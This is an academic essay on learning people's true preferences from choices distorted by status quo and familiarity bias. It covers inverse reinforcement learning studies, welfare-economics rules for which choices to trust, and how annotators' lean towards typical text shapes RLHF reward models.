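A similar restriction for pensions would be that a fund's value doesn't depend on whether the person already holds it. This would assign *k* to the bias rather than the reward, but only by treating all attachment to the current fund as error.

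Beth's detour suggests another kind of evidence, since she accepts a longer walk to stop herself making a choice she would regret. Similarly, if a saver asked her employer to make her choose a fund afresh every year, the request would suggest that she sees her own inertia as a mistake. The learner would still have to assume that her wishes when she plans ahead are the ones that count.

### Learning the planner from data

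An engineer who doesn't know which biases matter could try to learn the whole planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether this works. They were worried about systems that assume the wrong bias. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, but a system that blamed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

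The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It contains an approximate version of value iteration, a standard way of calculating how good each position is. The system can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Since behaviour alone can't settle the matter, the method needs assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. They combine it with one of two others:

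- **Some rewards are known.** The system trains the planner on tasks where it knows what the person wants, then uses that planner to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- **The person is nearly rational.** The system first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both versions on randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Each version received 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

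There were six simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two misjudged where their moves would take them (one overconfident and one underconfident). Each also had a noisy version. The score is the share of the attainable reward that a perfect planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function. The table averages the published scores for the demonstrators with and without noise.

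| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume a noisy-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, near-rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assume an optimal person, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but its advantage over assuming an optimal person came entirely from the noisy demonstrators. When demonstrators were systematically biased but not noisy, the two approaches did equally well. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of these demonstrators still reached the best square eventually, and knowing which square is best is nearly enough to score well.

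Learning a systematic bias helped most clearly with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the version with known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for assuming noisy rationality.

The neural network also has a drawback, because it plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning versions scored about 87%. (The near-rational version's score is 86.2% in the main text but 88.5% in the appendix.) Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but when the demonstrators were noisy, an exact planner with the wrong assumption did much worse than learning (last row of the table).

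One result from Shah and colleagues illustrates Christiano's point about accuracy, because the system that best predicted the demonstrator's behaviour was almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted. This system, which left out the near-rational start, correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on maps with rearranged walls, compared with 64% for the version with the near-rational start. But it recovered only 2.6% of the attainable reward.

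None of the demonstrators had a status quo bias. If one had, the near-rational version would probably have learned the bias as a preference whenever the reward function could depend on which option was current. This version first estimates the rewards using an optimal planner, which has no biases, so it can only attribute the effect to the rewards. Once the rewards explain the behaviour, later training is unlikely to change them much.

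### Where known rewards could come from

The version with known rewards avoids this problem if there are tasks where the person's reward is known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, created such tasks by giving each person four reward functions to aim for and asking for feedback five times on each. They used the answers to estimate how noisy the person's choices were, then used that estimate to learn rewards they didn't know. This worked better than assuming a standard noise level, even when people's errors were systematic.

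Adjusting the noise level can't correct for a default that never changes, though. If A is always the default, people choose it 73% of the time, and a noisy-rational model infers that they prefer A, whatever noise level it assumes. If each fund is the default half the time, people choose A about 42% of the time overall. The model then infers a preference for B, which is correct if *k* is an error, but with *α* at 1 it estimates the difference as 0.3 instead of 0.5.

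The same kind of calibration could measure a status quo effect directly. An experimenter could ask people to choose between two tokens, each worth a stated amount of money, and preselect the one that pays less. Anyone who understands the payments, cares only about the money and can switch with one click makes a mistake by keeping the preselected token. The experimenter can therefore estimate *k* and count all of it as error.

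The result is hard to apply to pensions because the token task leaves out attachment, trust in whoever chose the default, and the effort of switching, all of which may matter in the real choice. Suppose *k* is 0.4 for tokens and 1.5 for pension funds. The extra 1.1 could be genuine preference or stronger inertia because pension documents are duller.

The experimenter could instead ask people what they want from their pensions and treat the answers as known rewards. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that if the experimenter is wrong about which biases affect people's answers, the rewards will be wrong too, and nothing in the data will reveal the error. They used simulated people for this reason.

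### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues asked how much a learner could find out about a biased person's preferences if it already had the right planner. They found that biased people often revealed more than rational ones, contrary to what they had expected.

One study simulated eight departures from rational planning, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, each at a range of strengths. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and the learner had to identify the true reward function from 64 candidates. When the learner had 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, every departure except loss aversion, at its most favourable strength, helped it more than rational behaviour did. Many of the departures made the reward harder to infer at extreme strengths.

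A bias can make a person's reward function easier to infer, as it did in a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars under all four reward functions tested, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one the driver had. A short-sighted driver also merged when speed mattered less, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered enough. That difference gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

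A status quo effect can be informative in the same way. Suppose the advantage of fund A over fund B is −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and there is no noise. An unbiased person always picks the better fund, so their choice gives one bit of information: it shows which fund they prefer but not how strongly.

Now suppose each person leaves the default only if the other fund is better by more than 1.5, and the learner is given this threshold. If the learner observes each person's choices under both defaults, a quarter of people always choose A, a quarter always choose B, and half keep whichever fund is the default. These choices give 1.5 bits per person, more than an unbiased person would reveal, but they don't show which fund the people in the last group prefer. If A is always the default, the choices give only 0.8 bits, so the bias helps only when the default changes.

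The exception for loss aversion matters here because loss aversion is one proposed cause of the status quo effect. But Chan and colleagues counted any negative reward as a loss, while a model of the status quo effect would have to measure losses relative to the current option. Their result doesn't establish what would happen with losses measured that way.

They also found that assuming the right type of bias often beat the noisy-rational assumption, even if the strength was wrong, while assuming the wrong planner could do worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. For a status quo effect, getting the type right includes knowing whether the effect is an error.

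### What has changed since then

More recent methods have largely removed the technical obstacle that Shah and colleagues ran into. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On the 2019 grid test, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and did at least as well as the older method with known rewards.

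The method also worked on simulated robot tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the reward their method infers from a person's behaviour approaches the average reward of everyone in the training distribution who behaves that way, which is the best possible estimate given that behaviour. The proof assumes that the people whose rewards the method later infers resemble those in the training data.

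With the two funds, this average can hide differences in which fund is better for each person. Suppose everyone in the training data makes the same choices as the person in that example. For half of them, *k* is entirely genuine preference, so keeping A is worth 1 unit more than moving to B. For the other half, *k* is entirely error, so keeping A is worth 0.5 units less. The average is 0.25 units in favour of A, so the system would advise everyone with A to keep it, which is wrong for the second half. The system would also need the right label for each person in the training data, and someone would have to decide those labels. In the experiments, the simulator supplied them. Schwarzer and colleagues describe estimating them in other settings as an important open problem.

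Other recent work has made models of bias more realistic. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who thinks about only some of the objects on the road. The driver weighs how useful each object is for planning against the effort of keeping track of it, and has habits, such as ignoring ice. The method could reliably estimate these habits from 12 minutes of simulated driving in scenes taken from real traffic.

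This is close to one cause of the status quo effect, since a saver who ignores letters from her pension scheme doesn't consider the alternatives. But the method needs the driver's reward function as an input. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating bias and reward together to future work, along with tests on human behaviour.

In a simpler driving world, some habits were also harder to estimate than others. A habit of ignoring parked cars was hard to detect because hitting one carried such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually attended to them anyway. If savers behave similarly, observing them when a lot of money is at stake may reveal little about how inattentive they are the rest of the time.

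Three papers from 2026 relax other assumptions:

- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, which earlier methods share, that a person's way of behaving stays fixed. This could suit someone who is still finding out how good their fund is.
- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects demonstrations before and after directing a person's attention to features they had neglected. It fits one reward function to both sets and lets only the person's rationality differ. The same approach could compare choices made with and without a default, but assuming that the reward is the same in both would again make the status quo effect an error.
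- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) asks for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and looks for the whole set of reward functions that fit.

To apply a simple version of the last idea to the pension assistant, suppose that someone with fund A, who keeps it 73% of the time, loses at most 0.3 units on average by not always making the better choice. Moving to B can then be better than keeping A by at most 0.3/0.73, or about 0.4 units, and keeping A can be better than moving by at most 0.3/0.27, or about 1.1 units. These bounds don't determine which fund the assistant should recommend, but they do limit how much the person could lose from a wrong recommendation.

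None of these methods directly models the status quo effect, and a search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no method that does. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses a related question, whether a user's hidden bias is identifiable when people interact with AI systems.

The closest existing models describe perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their results. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) compares how much a learner benefits from this tendency and from learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Models of perseveration usually add a repetition term to the choice rule without changing the learned values. An engineer who applied such a model to the lecturer's pension would be assuming that her loyalty to the equal split is not a preference.

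## Which choices or other evidence should count as showing the real preference?

An engineer who models the lecturer's loyalty to her split as mere habit is making a judgement that economists also have to make when they recommend a pension default. Several economists have proposed explicit rules for which choices to trust. Other researchers look beyond choices to how people feel later or how they reached a decision. Each rule contains a normative assumption, and some leave out the people whom defaults affect most.

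### Choices that never conflict

The most cautious rule never overrules a person's choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) replaces standard revealed preference with an "unambiguous choice relation". Roughly, option *x* ranks above option *y* for a person if, in every frame, that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. A frame is a way of presenting the same options, including which one is the default.

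Under weak assumptions the relation has no cycles, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion that respects every choice discriminates more finely between options.

For example, three savers might each choose between funds A and B twice, once with A as the default and once with B. The first picks A both times, so A ranks above B for her. The second picks B both times. The third keeps whichever fund is the default, so neither fund ranks above the other for him. The rule gives no guidance about the third saver, although he is the only one whose pension depends on the default.

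Noisy choices make the problem worse. The person in the earlier two-fund example chose A 73% of the time when A was the default and 12% of the time when B was. They sometimes chose each fund under each default, so a strict reading of "never" ranks neither fund above the other. A looser rule could require a majority under every default, but each fund has a majority only when it is the default.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion can't rank everything and say that it "lends itself to principled refinements", which in practice means setting some choices aside. If the letter offering fund B went to the wrong address, an analyst could discard the choices made while A was the default, and the rest would favour B. But the choices don't show which letters were misaddressed, so the analyst needs other evidence to justify discarding them.

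Whether the third saver's choices conflict depends on how the analyst describes them. In a shorter paper, *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of the situation that aren't part of the options. They allow that such a feature might also count as a characteristic of the options, and say that their framework applies wherever one draws the line. If "the fund I already have" is a characteristic, then keeping A and moving to A are different options, and the third saver consistently prefers to keep what he has. If it is an ancillary condition, he has no ranking of the funds. The disagreement over *k*, the status quo effect, therefore becomes a disagreement over how to define an option.

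### People whom the default doesn't sway

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, want to say something about the savers whom Bernheim and Rangel leave unranked. They also want a method that works when each person chooses only once, as is usual outside the laboratory. They make four assumptions:

- Which option a person prefers doesn't depend on which one is the default (frame separability).
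- Who gets which default is unrelated to what they would choose, as when a lottery assigns it (frame exogeneity).
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option (the consistency principle).
- A default never pushes anyone away from itself (frame monotonicity).

Their example is a company that wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do, and 35% refuse. Under the fourth assumption, anyone who goes against a default would have made the same choice under the other one. So 40% of customers consistently share, 35% consistently refuse, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, the share who prefer to give permission is

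$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 53\%$$

No customer had to choose twice. The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so somewhere between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to give permission.

The 53% applies to everyone only if people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't. One way to check is to change how easily people follow the default without changing what they want. Suppose the company simplifies its privacy form, and permission becomes 45% under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Now 95% of customers are consistent, 20 points more than before, but the group who consistently share has grown by only 5 points. Just a quarter of the newly consistent customers therefore prefer to share. If the last 5% are like them, the share for the whole population is

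$$0.45 + 0.25 \times 0.05 \approx 46\%$$

The apparent majority for sharing has become a minority.

Goldin and Reck suggest that mental load, such as remembering a long number, could serve the same purpose as the simpler form. Pilli and Nallur's chatbot experiment happened to vary mental load, but the correction gives an impossible result on their budget question. By this method, 63% of people were consistent after the demanding task and 71% after the easy one. But the share who consistently chose the 60–40 division was 17% after the demanding task and only 10% after the easy one, so the newly consistent group would have to contain a negative number of people who prefer that division. Either the demanding task changed what people wanted, or groups of about 40 were too small for the method.

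Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment among new employees was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after it. Of the 63% who were consistent, 77.7% preferred to enrol. What that implies for everyone else depends on who follows defaults:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who do |
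|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have too little at stake to choose | 56% | 69% |

The second row is hard to believe, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred to enrol. The last two rows are closer than one might expect, and both show a clear majority preferring to enrol.

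The log-odds model used for the two funds resembles the last row. Suppose the 73% and 12% describe a group of savers with lasting differences in taste. Then 39% of them are consistent, and 31% of those prefer A. Under the log-odds model, 38% of the whole group prefer A, because the model implies that savers who follow the default are nearest to indifference. An engineer who adds a status quo term to a noisy-rational planner therefore also assumes something about who follows defaults.

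Frame separability is the assumption that matters most for status quo bias. If the lecturer values keeping her split because it is hers, her preference changes with her starting point and the method doesn't apply. Goldin and Reck do allow the effort of switching, such as filling in a tedious form, to keep people at the default, provided it doesn't change which option they would rather end up with. They consider the assumption safe for enrolment, since it is hard to imagine that how much people want to save depends on how their employer arranges the paperwork.

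They also consider whether employees treat the default as advice. If so, employees who had joined under the old rules should have moved towards the new default contribution rate, but they didn't.

A method that uses the consistency principle to remove status quo bias can leave familiarity bias untouched. A saver who picks a fund because she recognises its name will pick it under either default, so the method will record a genuine preference. Goldin and Reck make the same point about impatience.

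Frame monotonicity fails if some people reject defaults because they dislike being steered. In that case, most people may prefer option A even if most choose option B under either default. Suppose 30% of people choose A when B is the default, and 40% choose A when A is the default. The 30% might be contrarians who always reject the default, and the 40% might be followers who always accept it. If both groups really prefer A, then at least 70% of the population prefers A.

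### Choices without a default

A simpler rule is to remove the default and treat what people then choose as their real preference. The firm Handel studied did something like this when it made its employees enrol afresh. If everyone picks what they most want when nothing is preselected, those choices also reveal the preferences of people who follow defaults. For example, if 46% of the company's customers gave permission on a form with no preselected box, then (46 − 40)/25, or about a quarter, of the customers who follow the default would prefer to share.

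Goldin and Reck doubt that researchers can usually find such a frame for defaults or the order of options. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes experiments that support this doubt.

In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same amounts of money. The median valuation was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Both groups had to answer at every price, so none of the sellers could keep the mug by doing nothing. Requiring an active choice therefore removes inattention but not the effect of already owning something.

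A stricter rule would count only active choices by people who own neither option. This would make $3.12 the mug's true value. Infante and colleagues agree that being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but point out that this doesn't show which of the two figures is wrong.

Active choices can also conflict when people don't already own any of the options. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. There was no default to remove, and it is unclear why the choices made at either time should count as the real preference.

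### How people feel afterwards

If choices conflict, one could look at which ones people are glad they made. Levitt (2020) did this in *Heads or Tails*. For about a year from January 2013, his website offered to toss a coin for people who were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

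Some people followed the result of the coin toss. After two months, those whose toss came up in favor of a change were 25 percentage points more likely to report having made it than those whose toss came up against it. For decisions that independent raters had judged important, the difference was 11 points.

People also leaned towards the status quo at first. At two months, only half of those told to change had done so, while three quarters of those told to stay put had stayed. By six months, about 60% of each group had followed the coin, so much of the early lean may have been people delaying a change.

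Since chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been equally happy later unless the coin made a difference. Levitt divides the gap in happiness by the gap in behaviour:

$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{happiness after heads} - \text{happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads} - \text{share who changed after tails}}$$

For important decisions, the estimated effect of changing on happiness at six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. (Levitt sometimes calls it a seven-point scale, but some of the averages are above 7.) As a group, the people told to change were only about 0.24 points happier. The estimate is about nine times as large because Levitt attributes the whole gap to the 11 in 100 who changed because of the coin.

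People undecided enough to follow a coin toss should, on average, do equally well whether they change or stay. They did better when they changed, which Levitt takes as strong support for status quo bias. Swapping defaults can't provide this kind of evidence, because it measures only how often people stay, not whether they were right to stay.

The evidence is still shaky. For important decisions, the estimated gain in happiness at two months was 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.50, and less important decisions showed no gain at either date. Quitting a job and breaking up were the only important decisions that individually showed clear gains. The estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points, more than half the scale, and it came from a coin toss that changed the behaviour of about 7 people in 100. If being told to change also directly raised people's happiness by a tenth of a point, that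 alone would add about 0.9 points to the overall estimate for important decisions.

Levitt also relied on what people chose to report. He received 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The number fell partly because the experiment ended before some people were due their second survey. People who had obeyed the coin may have been more willing to reply. About 30% had named a friend or relative who could confirm what they did, so Levitt could check some of the reports. He concludes that the coin's influence on behaviour is probably overstated, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness estimate. Many participants were fans of his work, and all of them had sought help with a decision.

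Even if the result is right, it is an average for people who were close to changing. An assistant couldn't use it to determine whether the lecturer, who may never have considered changing, would be glad to have more stocks.

Happiness reports have some of the same defects as choices. Infante and colleagues note that people's satisfaction with their lives depends on which part of life they are thinking about. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties. People also want things other than happiness. Someone who stays in a dull job to support a sick parent may report less happiness than a colleague who left, and may still have chosen correctly by their own values.

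### What people say about their own bias

An assistant could ask the lecturer directly whether her inertia is a mistake. It might show her that she would keep whichever of two splits she already had, and ask which choice she would take back. The reversal tests are a structured form of this conversation.

Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons not to treat her answer as final. People are partly blind to their own biases, and even the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values. Her answer would therefore reflect how the assistant raised the subject as well as what she thinks.

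Levitt's participants weren't good at predicting their own behaviour either. Among those who had said they were certain to make a change, about 80% had made it two months later if the coin came up for change, but fewer than half had if it came up against. Still, getting the same answer from her in several orders and on several days is better evidence than twelve years of silence, though it can't be the only evidence.

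### How a person reached the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the learner sees only a person's actions. They use a game of poker to illustrate that the steps leading to an action can contain more information than the action itself.

Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely from the cards alone, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls.

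She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program she was running would know what she wanted.

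This works only if the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold some other quantity, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we would watch Alice in other situations, such as when she knows what Bob holds, though that also requires normative assumptions.

A record of the steps the lecturer took might show whether she ever opened the page that lists other funds. If she compared the funds for an hour and kept her split, that rules out inattention but not attachment or fear of regret. Such evidence separates causes of the status quo effect better than choices do, but it doesn't show whether to count each cause as an error or a preference.

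### Is there a preference underneath?

Most of these rules assume that a person has a definite but hidden preference. Infante and colleagues doubt this, and criticise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, in which an economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

On their account, this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can describe the shell, including why owners value mugs more than choosers do. But nobody describes how the inner agent thinks or where its preferences come from, and its rationality is just assumed. If we remove both the effect of owning the mug and the effect of not owning it, there may be no valuation left.

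They criticize the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, among others, who discuss a cafeteria where the display order affects what customers pick. Sunstein and Thaler say that such customers lack well-formed preferences. Yet they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they define bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The lecturer might meet all four conditions and still prefer whichever fund she had.

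Infante and colleagues state one of the objection's limits. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, it is reasonable to call paying more a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively. Nobody has such a ranking for mugs or for apples and chocolate bars.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also largely avoids the objection. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim explains that the rule defines welfare by choice and needs no unverifiable assumptions about underlying objectives. However, it gives no answer for people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck's method partly avoids the objection too. They note that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preferences can stop at the result for consistent ones. Only extending the result from the 53% to the whole population requires assuming that everybody has a hidden preference.

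*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives a different reply, distinguishing procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). It argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so we can look for a coherent set of preferences that fits a person without supposing that there is a rational reasoner inside them. This removes the odd psychological assumption, but several coherent sets may still fit equally well.

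Infante and colleagues have shown that inconsistency alone is no evidence of a hidden preference, but not that people who choose inconsistently never have one. For example, a saver who asks to move to fund B and then forgets to sign the form has a preference that her record doesn't show. But if the lecturer still gives different answers under different defaults after hearing all the facts and thinking it over, there may be no hidden preference for an assistant to discover.

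### What each rule means for collecting comparisons

Suppose a developer collecting data for a reward model asks annotators whether to replace an assistant's current answer with a new one. The annotators choose answer X 70% of the time when X is labeled "current" and 40% of the time when answer Y is. The last column gives the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry formula would assign.

| Rule | What the developer has to collect | Reward for X minus reward for Y |
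|---|---|---|
| Believe every verdict | One verdict per annotator, with X always labelled current | +0.85 |
| Swap the label and pool the verdicts | One verdict per annotator, with the label assigned at random | +0.20 |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Verdicts from the same annotator under both labels | No single number, because some annotators have no ranking |
| Goldin and Reck | One verdict per annotator, with the label assigned at random | +0.29 for consistent annotators, and between −0.41 and +0.85 for all |
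| Active choice | Verdicts with no label | Whatever the unlabelled verdicts imply |
| Later satisfaction | Answers assigned to users at random, and a survey some time afterwards | Depends on how the developer converts satisfaction into reward |

Swapping the label and pooling the verdicts is easy, but the verdicts of annotators who follow the label split evenly and pull the result towards a tie. Goldin and Reck make this point about referendums whose wording affects the vote. In the pension data, pooling would put support for enrolment at 67.5%, compared with 77.7% among consistent employees.

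Asking the same annotator twice gives more information about that person, but the first choice may influence the second. If the annotator's choice changes, the developer should record no ranking, rather than record the two answers as equally good. Goldin and Reck's method avoids asking twice, but it needs either many annotators for each pair or an assumption that lets the developer pool similar pairs. The developer would also have to record annotators' characteristics or vary how much time they get, to learn whether those who follow labels want something different from the rest.

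Process evidence alone doesn't supply a reward. The developer could use a log of whether the annotator opened both answers, and for how long, to decide which verdicts to discount. Annotators' comments on their own verdicts could also help with this, preferably if the order of the questions is varied. When answers have an objective ranking, such as when only one of two programs runs, the developer can check the verdicts directly, much as one can check energy tariffs.

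Most comparisons for reward models satisfy the active-choice rule, since neither answer is the current one, but familiarity can still influence annotators' verdicts. The developer could apply Goldin and Reck's method to familiarity only with two versions of each answer that differed solely in how familiar they felt. Rewriting an answer in less familiar words might approximate this, but it also changes the answer, and annotators may have good reasons to prefer the usual words.

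## Do reward models for language models learn a lean towards the familiar?

Researchers have measured how much annotators' judgments lean towards familiar text, and have looked for the same lean in trained models. They have done much less work on whether reward models favour advice to leave things as they are, which is a separate question.

Interest in familiar text grew out of a common complaint that chatbots trained on human preferences tend to give a narrow range of answers, a problem known as mode collapse. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same pun about a mugging each time. Most earlier researchers blamed the training algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues blame the data, because they think annotators systematically prefer conventional text. They call this typicality bias and connect it to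 findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect and people's tendency to find easily read text more truthful.

### A reward with a familiarity term

Zhang and colleagues write the score that a reward model learns for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Base models learn from huge amounts of writing, so they give conventional answers a higher probability than odd ones. *α* is the strength of the annotators' lean (unrelated to the *α* in the noisy-rational formula). *ε* is noise that depends only on the request, so it changes both answers' scores equally and doesn't affect which one scores higher.

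If *α* is 1, annotators choose between two equally good answers in proportion to the base model's probabilities, so an answer that is 1.5 times as probable as the other wins 60% of comparisons. If *α* is 0, it wins half of them.

Familiarity varies from pair to pair, unlike the earlier formula's *b*, which is a constant push towards staying. An analyst can therefore estimate *α*, using a base model to measure familiarity.

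### Evidence from human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

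It did more often than expected by chance. *α* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

These figures use the average log-likelihood per token, where a token is the word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit. The published odds ratios imply that one standard deviation of the difference within a pair was about 0.6. In such a pair, each token of the likelier answer is, on average, about 1.8 times as probable. The fitted model predicts that people will rate that answer more helpful 59% or 60% of the time. (The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* describes a difference of this size as raising the chance by 17 to 19 percentage points, but its table gives that figure for a difference twice as large.)

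Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness, Zhang and colleagues got somewhat lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

They also used five smaller base models to check four collections of comparisons, sampling 2,500 pairs from each collection. The table shows how often the base model gave the higher probability to the answer the annotators preferred.

| Collection | Who judged | Agreement across the five base models |
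|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer 2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

This is much weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test because it doesn't hold quality fixed. If better answers also tend to be more probable, a base model's rankings will agree with annotators' choices even if the annotators don't favor the familiar. The UltraFeedback verdicts come from another language model, so they don't show what people prefer. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with chance.

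### How the lean narrows a model's answers

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The training then maximises

$$E\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *π* is the trained model's distribution over answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from the base model's, and *β* is the weight on the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

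$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When we put the familiarity model into this formula, the noise term cancels because it multiplies the probability of every answer by the same amount. The familiarity term becomes a power of the base probability, since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

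Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *α* equals *β*, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained model produces the first answer 69% of the time. That share rises to 88% with an exponent of 5 and 98% with an exponent of 10. Familiarity acts as a tie-breaker, which matters most for requests with many good answers, such as requests for jokes or stories.

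A less familiar answer can still win if it is sufficiently better. In the same example, the 40% answer reaches an equal share if its true value is higher by about 0.41(*α* + *β*). The *α* part offsets the annotators' lean, and the *β* part offsets the advantage that the penalty gives the more familiar answer by treating the base model's behaviour as a kind of default. That advantage would exist even if annotators had no lean.

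Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the lean is in the verdicts.

### From ratings to the exponent

It is tempting to put 0.57 into the formula for the exponent, but this would be a mistake. The derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. For answers that are *L* tokens long, the two differ by a factor of *L*, and the exponent becomes

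$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{L\beta}$$

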